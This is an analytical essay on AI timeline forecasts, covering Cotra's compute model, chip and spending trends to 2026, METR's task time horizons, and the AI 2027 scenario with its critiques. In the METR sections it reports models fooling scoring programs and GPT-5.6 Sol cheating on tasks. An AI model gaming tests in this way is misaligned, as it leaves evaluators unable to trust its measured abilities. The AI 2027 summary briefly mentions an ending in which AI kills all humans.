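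Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, thought the whole method was misguided. He expected AI earlier than Cotra did because he thought researchers would find a new approach that made the calculation irrelevant. By the time of the retrospective, no such approach had appeared, and the existing one had kept improving with scale. Cotra's premises were more accurate than Yudkowsky's on this point, although Yudkowsky was closer on the date.

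Another critic, the blogger Nostalgebraist, argued that the elaborate model mostly restated one assumption, that computing would keep getting cheaper. Nostalgebraist added, almost in passing, that Cotra's forecast for algorithms relied heavily on a single study of image recognition. Cotra had admitted to spending less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model, and that part turned out to contain the largest error.

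The study, by Hernandez and Brown, had found that the computation needed to match a 2012 image classifier halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress, reasoning that researchers find it easier to improve on a narrow, well-defined test than on something as broad as transformative AI. Algorithms for leading AI systems improved about threefold a year, compared with the roughly 30% a year Cotra had assumed. Later research found that measured progress varies about tenfold with the difficulty of the task, and that matching an old image classifier was an easy task with few gains left to make.

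Crox (2025), in *Takeoff speeds update*, put the newer measurements into Davidson's model. Physical computation in the largest runs was growing four- to fivefold a year. With algorithms improving threefold, effective compute was growing about twelvefold, compared with the original 2.5-fold. In the simplified calculation, the same requirements give very different dates at these rates:

| Requirement, in operations | Cotra's trends (2.5-fold a year) | With the 16-month halving (3.1-fold) | As later measured (12-fold) |
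|---|---|---|---|
| 10³³ | 2044 | 2039 | 2029 |
| 10³⁴ | 2047 | 2041 | 2030 |
| 10³⁵ | 2049 | 2043 | 2031 |

If computing power grows at the fastest rate, a tenfold error in the estimate of how much is needed moves the date by only eleven months. The growth rate mattered more than the biological comparisons, such as those with worms and genomes, that Cotra's critics mostly argued about.

Crox's version of Davidson's full model gave an average date of 2030 for full automation of the economy, compared with about 2040 in the original. In Crox's own breakdown, the faster growth accounts for only about half of this change, moving the date to late 2034, although Astral Codex Ten attributes the change to growth. The rest comes from Crox's estimate that the AI systems of 2024 could already automate 2.5% of AI research tasks, which lowers the requirement for full automation from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² operations.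 Crox concedes that this estimate is hard to support with evidence. The scenarios gave dates from 2026 to 2035, and the earliest has not come true.

By 2022, Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety lab Apollo Research had noticed another weakness. Cotra used a range of values for the training requirement but a single value for each growth rate, so the model understated the uncertainty. If she had allowed for the chance that algorithms were improving threefold a year, the probability of arrival by 2030 would have been well above 8% from the start.

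Readers of Cotra's 2022 post questioned whether there would be enough training data. The median transformative model in the report needed 22 trillion data points, while one estimate put all publicly available text at about 3.2 trillion tokens (pieces of words). New scaling results also showed that larger models need more data than Cotra had assumed. Developers have since partly addressed the shortage by having a model attempt problems whose answers a computer can check, then training the next model on the successful attempts. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, updated in October 2026, says this method largely removes the data shortage, though it works best in fields such as mathematics and coding.

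A review posted with the original draft compared Cotra's framework to a climate model and defended it as the right starting point for every forecast. Anyone who thinks data is the real constraint can enter a higher requirement and a slower trend. This flexibility makes the framework hard to refute, but it also makes the date depend on the numbers the user enters.

### Why 2030 is a special date

Fast growth brings the date forward, but it also uses up resources. 80,000 Hours argues that the investment and research staff behind AI progress cannot keep growing at current rates much beyond 2030. Unless AI is capable enough by about then to sustain its own progress, that progress would slow significantly. 80,000 Hours makes a "serious argument" for AGI by 2030, which it defines as a system better than humans at almost all cognitive tasks, and puts the chance of AGI by 2035 above 50%.

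Crox attributes the growth in training computation to two yearly trends: spending on hardware rose about 2.5 times, and the hardware became 35% to 60% more cost-effective. According to Crox, after about 2030 each leading company would have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers for its next generation of models, and about as much again to serve customers. Crox doubts that investors would pay for this unless AGI looked very close. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) likewise expected the growth of computation to begin slowing in about four years.

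The slowdown matters because each increase in effective compute is another chance to reach an unknown requirement. Suppose a forecaster thinks the requirement lies within the next ten factors of ten, with a 10% chance for each. While effective compute grows tenfold a year, developers have a 10% chance of reaching the requirement each year, or 40% over the first four years. Growth then drops to 2.5-fold a year, so the next factor of ten takes two and a half years and the chance falls to 4% a year. The total probability reaches 50% in the middle of the seventh year and 90% ten years later.

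Cotra's 2022 forecast had the same shape with a later peak. It gave each year from 2036 to 2040 a chance of almost 4%, and each remaining year of the 2040s about 1%. One reader objected that nobody could know so precisely when growth would stall. The same objection applies to 2030. A forecaster who is unsure whether the slowdown will begin in 2028 or 2034 should expect the yearly chance to decline gradually.

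### Chips, money and power in 2026

Growth in chips has slowed since its peak, but figures from 2026 don't show that it is about to stop. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that the computing capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Signs of further slowing were not statistically significant and could reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) reports an earlier estimate of 3.3-fold a year since 2022, which is probably higher because it included the surge of 2023. Cotra assumed slower growth than any of these estimates, since her trends for prices and spending after 2025 imply less than twofold a year.

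The computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, which is faster than the supply of chips and can't last. In January 2026 the world had more than 15 million H100 equivalents, a unit based on an Nvidia chip, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% of full speed, 15 million of them could do nearly 5 × 10²⁸ operations in three months, so a run the size of Grok 4's would need about 1% of them. If the largest runs keep growing fivefold a year and the world's total computing power grows 2.5-fold, that share doubles every year and passes 10% in 2029. Several companies compete for the same chips and need most of them to serve customers, so by about then the largest runs would probably have to grow no faster than the total supply.

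Individual data centers show a similar pattern. Epoch AI found that the capacity of the largest one has doubled every seven months since August 2024, from 80,000 H100 equivalents to 760,000 in May 2026. If that trend continued, the largest would have about 5 million by January 2028. The largest site planned for that date, Meta's Hyperion, would have 3.7 million, which is somewhat below the trend but more than three times the capacity planned for the largest site in July 2026. Construction plans therefore support fast growth into early 2028 if builders keep to their schedules, but the plans don't extend to 2030.

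Money looks like a tighter limit. In June 2026 Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, they would have to borrow, draw on savings or find new revenue. Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site reached about 700,000 H100 equivalents in March 2026 and had cost about $35 billion. If the computing power of the largest site keeps doubling every seven months and hardware becomes 35% to 60% more cost-effective each year, the largest site in March 2030 would cost between $600 billion and $1.2 trillion. AI companies' sales are growing, and 80,000 Hours puts them at more than $100 billion a year, but a year of sales at that level would not pay for one such site.

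Electricity is also becoming a constraint. The New Carlisle data center has a capacity of 1.1 gigawatts, and by July 2026 AI computing worldwide drew tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York state uses.

A slowdown in chips alone would not reduce the yearly chance of arrival by very much, because algorithms contribute a large part of the growth:

| Growth of computation each year | Growth of algorithms | Effective compute | Factors of ten covered each year |
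|---|---|---|---|
| Fourfold, as in recent years | Threefold | 12-fold | 1.1 |
| 2.5-fold, in line with chip supply | Threefold | 7.5-fold | 0.9 |
| 1.5-fold, if spending stops rising | Threefold | 4.5-fold | 0.65 |
| 1.5-fold, if spending stops rising | 1.3-fold, as Cotra assumed | Twofold | 0.3 |

The chance falls sharply only if progress in algorithms slows as well. That could happen, because researchers need chips for their experiments and companies can't keep multiplying their research staff. But Davidson's feedback would help most in that situation. If AI can do a large share of the research by the time companies run short of people and money, progress might not slow at all after 2030.

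## 2025 and 2026: the length of task that AI agents can finish

Forecasters who work from computing power have to assume how much computation transformative AI needs, and nobody can check that number in advance. In March 2025 METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI systems, published a way to track progress from the work that AI can already do. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks, then gives the same tasks to AI agents, which are AI models that use tools, such as the ability to run code, to work on a task step by step without help. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, at which it succeeds half the time. The horizon was two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, and about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, according to a summary of METR's paper on the software blog emptysqua.re. By November 2026 the best models had a horizon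 of about a working week.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and records how long they take. These professionals have about five years' experience on average, and in the original study they earned more for succeeding or finishing quickly. The shortest tasks are as simple as looking up a fact. One of the longest, which takes a specialist about eight hours, is to speed up a Python program by running it on a graphics chip.

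About four people typically try each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. For 29% of the tasks, METR has no valid timings, often because too few people succeeded, so it uses an expert's estimate instead (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*).

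Agents then attempt each task six times, and a program scores the results. Staff at METR review suspicious successes, because models sometimes find ways to fool the scoring program. For each model, METR fits a curve relating the chance of success, *p*, to the human time, *t*:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*

A more capable model has a higher α, and β sets how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. When *p* is 50%, the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is the length at which log₂ *t* = α/β. When *p* is 80%, the left side is about 1.39, so log₂ *t* at the 80% horizon is lower by about 1.39/β.

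A model's 50% and 80% horizons can be far apart. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* puts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at 14 hours for 50% success but only one hour for 80%. The same curve would give about 13 minutes for 90%. The shorter figures matter more to an employer who can't easily check the work.

The time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI can finish, not how long it can work alone. Agents usually finish several times faster than people do. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance at every two-hour task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results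 on the rest.

The people METR timed had never seen the code. Someone who already works on a project would often be quicker, so METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. If METR had timed experienced staff on their own projects, the same AI would have a shorter horizon.

### Doubling every seven months, or every four

METR's first study used 170 tasks and found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. An exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* re-estimated the horizons of 14 models using 228 tasks. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

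| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

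The last row comes from a later measurement on the same tasks. Over the whole period since 2019, the doubling time was still 196 days, which METR rounds up to seven months. For models released since 2023, it was 131 days, or 4.3 months, with a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days. For models released since 2024, it was 89 days.

Part of this faster growth comes from the change of tasks, because the old set gave a doubling time of 165 days for the period since 2023. With the new set, the estimated length of task that AI can finish fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5, which makes the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones.

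Errors in the human times affect the horizons much more than they affect the trend. If every task really took people half as long as METR assumed, every horizon would halve and the doubling time would stay the same. ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* to allow for failed human attempts and guessed times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if METR's human times were wrong by as much as people typically differ from each other, the horizons would be too long or too short by a factor of 2.3, equivalent to about five months of progress at the faster rate.

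ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, which would bias the trend. Those people would have finished sooner than average, so the long tasks would look shorter than they are and the estimated horizons of recent models would be too low.

The horizon estimates also depend on the choice of curve. In March, METR (2026) estimated that capping task lengths at eight hours would lower the 50% horizons by 10% to 15%, and that the 80% horizons should perhaps be about 20% higher.

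Nguyen and Fithian doubt METR's assumption that a task becomes harder for AI by the same amount each time the human time it requires doubles. When they estimated the relationship from the data instead, 30-minute tasks were barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks. Raising an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

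GPT-4 started in the easy range, so some of the growth since 2023 required less improvement than it seems to. But the easy range can't explain the pace of 2025. The horizon rose from one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February to 5.3 hours for Opus 4.5 in November. That is 2.4 doublings in nine months, or one every 3.7 months, though a rate based on just two models is very uncertain.

### METR runs out of long tasks

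By early 2026, the best models could do most of METR's tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks that take at least eight hours. The estimate of how long a task Opus 4.6 can finish is therefore imprecise. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, gave its 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours and advised against taking the central figure literally. At the faster doubling rate, going from the low end of that interval to the high end would take more than 15 months.

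Opus 4.6 could also do at least one much longer task. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a post from April 2026, cites an Epoch AI test in which the model rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own, a job Epoch AI believed would take a human engineer weeks. The post predicted that METR's tasks would not show a significant difference between Opus 4.6 and its much stronger successor, Claude Mythos Preview, because the confidence intervals were so wide.

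In May, METR added Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, METR (2026) ran the next model, Claude Mythos 5, on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities. Based partly on information from Anthropic, METR judged Mythos 5 to be roughly on trend. It thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. Mythos 5 sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on a more open-ended research task it chose poorly which measures of success to pursue.

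When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol the same month, the model cheated on some tasks, which made measurement even harder. Its horizon was about 11 hours when METR counted those attempts as failures, 71 hours when it excluded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement.

The set of 228 tasks can therefore no longer measure the best models. In November 2026, METR published results from an expanded set, with tasks that would take people far longer, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that the horizon has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Faisal gives no confidence interval. The human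 times for many of the longest tasks in the expanded set are estimates, so the figure could easily be wrong by as much as the earlier ones were.

### Has progress sped up?

Combining many tests is another way to deal with the shortage of hard tasks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) merges 37 benchmarks into one score, using a method from educational testing that lets examiners compare students who took different tests. Each model has an ability and each test item has a difficulty, and the chance of a correct answer depends on the gap between them. On a typical item, a model whose ability equals the difficulty is right half the time, and a model one unit better is right 73% of the time. A new model can skip the easy benchmarks that older models took and get a score from difficult ones alone.

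Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on the ECI and GPT-5 scores 150, but the 20-point difference doesn't correspond to any particular amount of work. Nguyen and Fithian describe this as a tradeoff of combining so many benchmarks. A time horizon is easier to interpret, but METR can measure it only on tasks that people have also done or whose length an expert can estimate.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) looked for a change of pace in four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index from WeirdML, which tests how well models write machine-learning code. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. The simplest was a straight line, which means steady progress. Another used separate straight lines for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and for all other models. A third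 allowed at most one change of pace, on whatever date fitted the data best. The other five allowed progress to keep getting faster, and the most extreme was a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a definite date.

A flexible curve can fit past data well and still predict badly, so Epoch AI compared the curves by their predictions. For METR's horizons, it first fitted each curve to models released up to January 2024 and measured its prediction error over the next six months. It then added one more model, fitted the curves again and repeated the comparison until the data ran out. It ranked the curve with the smallest average error as the best. To check whether this result depended on individual models, Epoch AI dropped models one at a time and counted any curve that beat the best one in at least 5% of these trials as close to the best.

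Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Across those three, separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best. Reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers haven't focused on in training. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

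Forecasts depend heavily on which curve is right. If progress follows two straight lines, it sped up once, in 2024, and has been fast but steady since, whereas on an upward-bending curve each doubling will take less time than the last. Several of the upward-bending curves predicted nearly as well as the two lines, and Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate. The three measures that sped up consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where training on computer-checked answers works best, so other abilities may not have sped up as much.

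The evidence since April is mixed. Anthropic's own version of the ECI has risen about twice as fast since October 2025 as it did before, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI). METR's new doubling time of 3.6 months is shorter than the 4.3 months it found in January, but longer than the 89 days (about 2.9 months) it found for models since 2024. Todd, writing in spring 2026, thought the most likely explanation for Mythos Preview's sudden strength was a fluke or an unusually large training run. An unusually large run brings forward progress that would have come later, and developers can't repeat such a jump with every model.

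### How long until a month of work?

If the trend continues, the time until AI can do tasks of a given length is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings still needed:

months = doubling time × log₂(target length ÷ current horizon)

Suppose the best model in spring 2026 had an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours, which is between Todd's figure of one hour for Opus 4.6 and Todd's prediction of six hours for Mythos Preview. A working month is about 167 hours, which is 54 times as long, or 5.75 doublings. The horizon would reach a working month in 25 months if it doubled every 4.3 months, or in 40 months if it doubled every seven, so between spring 2028 and summer 2029.

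The newest measurement brings the date much closer. GPT-6 Astra's horizon is about 40 hours, a working week, so it has to double only about twice more to reach a working month. That would take seven months at the latest rate and 14 months at the slowest. But METR's headline figures are for 50% success, and this one probably is too. Todd predicted that Mythos Preview would have a horizon of about 40 hours at 50% success and six hours at 80%. If the same ratio applies to GPT-6 Astra, its 80% horizon is also about six hours.

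| Starting point | Length of task | Doubling every 3.6 months | Every 4.3 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 hours at 80% success, April 2026 | One month | January 2028 | May 2028 | August 2029 |
| 40 hours at 50% success, November 2026 | One month | July 2027 | August 2027 | February 2028 |
| 6 hours at 80% success, November 2026 | One month | April 2028 | August 2028 | September 2029 |
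| 40 hours at 50% success, November 2026 | One year | July 2028 | November 2028 | March 2030 |
| 6 hours at 80% success, November 2026 | One year | May 2029 | November 2029 | October 2031 |

On these assumptions, AI can do month-long software tasks before 2030 at any of the three rates. It can also do year-long tasks with 80% success before 2030, unless the horizon goes back to doubling every seven months. That could happen, since the growth of computing power may slow by then.

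Forecasts that extended the trend have recently been too cautious. In January 2026 Cotra predicted a 50% horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would be above 40 hours. The long-run doubling time implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but Cotra raised the figure in case the recent trend was faster. By March Cotra considered this forecast much too conservative. GPT-6 Astra's horizon of a working week is at the top of Cotra's range, although METR measured it on different tasks.

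The trend could also steepen. An AI that could do any task a human expert can, however long the task, would have an infinite time horizon. If such an AI arrives, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. METR made this argument in its first paper. Many people expect the change to come early, because the planning and error correction needed for a task of several weeks should also help with one of several months. A reader of Todd's article objected that a junior programmer who can complete a major feature in a few weeks still can't direct a large project for years. The objection is reasonable, since longer projects involve kinds of decisions that rarely come up in short ones. But it doesn't count against a steady exponential, which already allows for longer tasks being harder.

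### No agreed horizon equals a job

The extrapolations use a month or a year of work as the target, but nobody has shown that an AI able to finish tasks of either length could replace an employee. METR says an eight-hour horizon would not let AI automate all jobs. METR's test tasks come almost entirely from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In follow-up work on other fields, it found similar exponential growth but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

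METR's tasks also have clear instructions and a result that a program can score, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that are hard to measure. Even in programming, passing an automatic test doesn't make the work acceptable. METR found that maintainers of software projects would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass the tests in SWE-bench, a well-known coding benchmark. Some changes broke other code, and others ignored the project's conventions or didn't fix the bug. The maintainers judged only first attempts, which human programmers often have to revise too.

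In its original study, METR listed 16 features that make a task messy, such as mistakes that can't be undone or success that is hard to recognize. Agents did worse on messier tasks, but their success on messy and tidy tasks improved at a similar rate. If that continues, messiness will delay AI only for a limited time. For example, if the horizon on messy work is a tenth of the horizon on tidy work, AI would need 3.3 more doublings to catch up, which would take 14 months at the faster rate and 23 at the slower.

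But a program could score even the messiest of those tasks. For the November 2026 update, METR added work that requires judgment. It asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing a research direction takes the same kind of judgment, so AI may remain weak at an important part of research while its time horizon on software tasks keeps growing. One round of results can't show how fast models are improving at such work.

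In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares the trend with OpenAI's and Google's figures on how well AI does their own staff's work. Extending METR's measurements with ECI scores gives the best models of September 2026 an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. According to Naam, this is 133 times the horizon OpenAI found on its own work and 177 times the one Google found, which implies horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

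The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap. The 26.7 hours is an estimate rather than a METR measurement, and it is for a stronger model than the two companies tested. Comparing the same models lowers the ratios to 33 and 41. Some critics also suggested to Naam that some of the companies' tasks may be impossible. If more than a fifth were impossible, no AI could reach 80% success.

Even a gap this large would affect the date less than the rate of growth would. A horizon of 12 minutes in September 2026 would have to double 9.7 times to reach a month of work. That would happen in the second half of 2029 if the horizon on real work doubled every 3.6 months, and in 2032 if it doubled every seven months. Naam's more important claim is that the horizon on real work is growing much more slowly than the one on benchmarks. That claim rests on OpenAI's figures from June to October 2026, which is too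 short a period to establish a trend.

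## April 2025 to January 2026: the AI 2027 scenario and a move to later dates

METR published its first time horizons in March 2025, and within weeks a team of forecasters used them to support one of the most widely read predictions about AI. *AI 2027*, published on April 3, tells a month-by-month story in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and far surpasses humans by the end of the year. Its authors were Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher; Eli Lifland, who tops the all-time ranking of the RAND Forecasting Initiative; Thomas Larsen; Romeo Dean; and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text to make it livelier. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people. Over the next nine months, critics found errors in the model behind the forecast, and Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their predicted dates two to four years later.

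### What the scenario depicts

The first half of the story, which Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that builds a series of AI systems, each of which helps develop the next.

| Date in the scenario | What happens | Speed of algorithmic progress, relative to research without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | AI agents go on sale but are unreliable | – |
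| Early 2026 | Agent-1 helps with OpenBrain's research | 1.5 times |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 nearly matches top experts at designing and running experiments | 3 times |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 is a superhuman coder | 4 times |
| June 2027 | Most of OpenBrain's staff can no longer contribute usefully | 10 times |
| September 2027 | One copy of Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human | 50 times |
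| December 2027 | AI is much better than the best humans at every cognitive task | – |

China steals Agent-2 in February 2027, and fear of losing the race discourages both China and the United States from slowing down. The story has two endings, one in which AI kills all humans by the middle of 2030 and one that is more hopeful.

A speed of 1.5 means that OpenBrain makes as much progress on algorithms in a week as it would have made in a week and a half without AI. AI 2027 attributes about half of all AI progress to computing power, which still grows at its usual rate, so a tenfold speed-up in algorithms makes AI as a whole improve only about five times as fast. AI 2027 also allows for bottlenecks. In March 2027 OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 copies of the best human programmer, each working at 30 times human speed, but algorithms improve only four times as fast because the company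 has too few chips to run all the experiments.

AI 2027 expresses more confidence in the part of its scenario up to the end of 2026, which mostly extends existing trends. It says the events of 2027 could plausibly happen about five times faster or slower than in the story.

The authors' medians for the superhuman coder ranged from 2028 to 2030, and their most likely years were 2027 and 2028. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 when work on the scenario began and moved to 2028 shortly before publication. *Comments on AI 2027*, a response on LessWrong, calls the title a strange choice because, if the authors' own medians were right, events would discredit the warning just before people needed it.

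### How the model produced its dates

In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) explained how they estimated the arrival date of the superhuman coder, a more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder (AC). An AI system meets it if the company can use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many copies of the system as it has research engineers, with each copy finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

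Their simpler method extends METR's trend. It starts from the 80% time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 15 minutes, and assumes that the horizon doubles every 4.5 months at first. Lifland's middle estimate of the horizon a superhuman coder needs was ten working years. Jurkovic's was a month and a half. Lifland gave a 45% chance, and Jurkovic 40%, that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes *T* months and each later one is shorter by a fraction *a*, then *n* doublings take

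months = *T* × (1 − (1 − *a*)ⁿ) ÷ *a*

As *n* grows, the total approaches *T*/*a*, which is 45 months for these values. The curve therefore reaches any required horizon, however long, by the end of 2028.

| 80% horizon needed | Doublings from 15 minutes | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 working months (Jurkovic) | 10 | Late 2028 | Summer 2027 |
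| 10 working years (Lifland) | 16 | Spring 2031 | Spring 2028 |
| 1,200 working years (top of Lifland's range) | 23 | Late 2033 | Summer 2028 |
| Infinite | – | Never | End of 2028 |

If the time horizon of AIs doubles at a steady rate, raising the horizon needed to replace programmers from ten years to 1,200 years delays the superhuman coder by two and a half years. If each doubling takes less time than the last, the delay is only four months. The assumption about doubling times therefore matters more than the required horizon, though the latter looks like the hardest question.

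Lifland and Jurkovic expected doublings to get shorter for two main reasons. The recent trend was faster than the long-run one, and going from one-month to two-month tasks seems a smaller step for people than going from one-day to two-day tasks. They then added about four months for making the AI cheap and fast enough, and subtracted about one because companies have better models than they release. They also assumed that AI would speed up AI research before then, so even the "steady" version speeds up in the full model. Both forecasters got a median of 2027.

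Lifland preferred a more complex method that estimates the gap between benchmarks and real work. It starts from the date when AI is expected to match the best humans on RE-Bench, a METR benchmark of research engineering tasks, and adds the months needed to overcome each remaining difficulty at the 2024 rate of progress. FutureSearch's professional forecasters made their own estimates.

| What AI still has to master | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
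|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long projects | 18 months | 16 | 13 |
| Large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Vague goals, with no tests supplied | 6 | 3 | 18 |
| Several linked projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| The company's own specialized work | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Low cost and high speed | 7 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 15 |
| Sum of the middle estimates | 43 | 33 | 75 |

FutureSearch expected month-long projects to take the least time of the three, but its total was the largest, mostly because of messy work, cost and the unknown. The method gave medians of 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch. After allowing for influences outside the models, such as politics and the economy, the three forecasters settled on 2030, 2028 and 2033.

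### The critique by titotal

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal examined the code. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) objected mainly to the curve with shrinking doubling times, which would predict a superhuman coder before 2030 even if today's AI had a horizon of a nanosecond and the job required one of a trillion years. No data supported the 10% figure, and the original model included no uncertainty about it.

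The model also fitted the past badly. Run backward, it implied that help from AI made AI progress 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic had estimated the gain in algorithmic progress at 3% to 30%. The RE-Bench method began with a curve fitted to benchmark scores, but the simulation never used that curve and relied instead on a range of dates entered by each forecaster. The team had also widely shared a graph as the scenario's prediction, although it didn't come from the model.

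titotal drew six curves, each a defensible fit to METR's measurements, to show how little the data constrained the forecast. Their predicted arrival times for the superhuman coder ranged from less than a year away to never. On the two fastest curves, one of which was the scenario's own curve with Jurkovic's middle values, AI would reach Jurkovic's threshold of a month and a half of work at 80% success by the middle of 2026. No model came close by then. Even in November 2026, the best model had a horizon of about one working week at the easier standard of 50% success.

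That result counts against the fastest versions, but it doesn't show whether the doubling time is getting shorter. Starting from 15 minutes in March 2025, the 80% horizon would reach about five hours after 20 months if the doubling time stayed constant, and about 12 hours if it kept shrinking. Estimates for the best models of autumn 2026 range from about six hours to 27 hours.

Lifland and Kokotajlo thanked titotal, paid a $500 reward for finding the errors and agreed that the graph was misleading. They defended the model as the least bad one available. They argued that nobody could test every part of such a model against data, and that leaving out a factor because it is hard to measure amounts to assuming it has no effect. Lifland had revised the model in May, before the critique came out, mainly to allow for research getting harder as easy discoveries run out. The revision moved the model's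 medians to 2029 and 2030, but the model still gave a 25% to 40% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027.

*Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* attributes much of the dispute to disagreement over how closely a model should match past data. On that question, titotal asks for more than any forecast of a new technology can deliver. But titotal does show that the model's results followed mostly from its authors' guesses. Kokotajlo had expected AGI in 2027 since December 2022, long before there was a METR trend to extend, so the model was at best a check on a date he already held. In December 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic reported another error, in how the code phased in AI's help with research. Halfway to the superhuman coder, progress should have been 1.87 times as fast as without AI, but the code made it 3.06 times as fast. This error had made the median about nine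 months too early.

### Why forecasters moved later during 2025

The AI Futures Project has collected Kokotajlo's and Lifland's past medians for AGI, by which they mean roughly Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI).

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July (Lifland) or August (Kokotajlo) 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
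| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Lifland moved his forecast later in 2025, but by far less than the 29 years his median had moved earlier since 2021. He attributed the July change to the corrections to the model and to a METR trial in which AI tools had slowed experienced developers down. Kokotajlo wrote in November 2025 that events were running somewhat behind the scenario, and he expected the recent burst of progress on time horizons to fade. He thought companies had achieved it by rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning, in which a model practices on tasks and learns from its successes, and that they couldn't continue at that rate once such training used most of their computing. The burst had not faded by November 2026, according to METR's figures.

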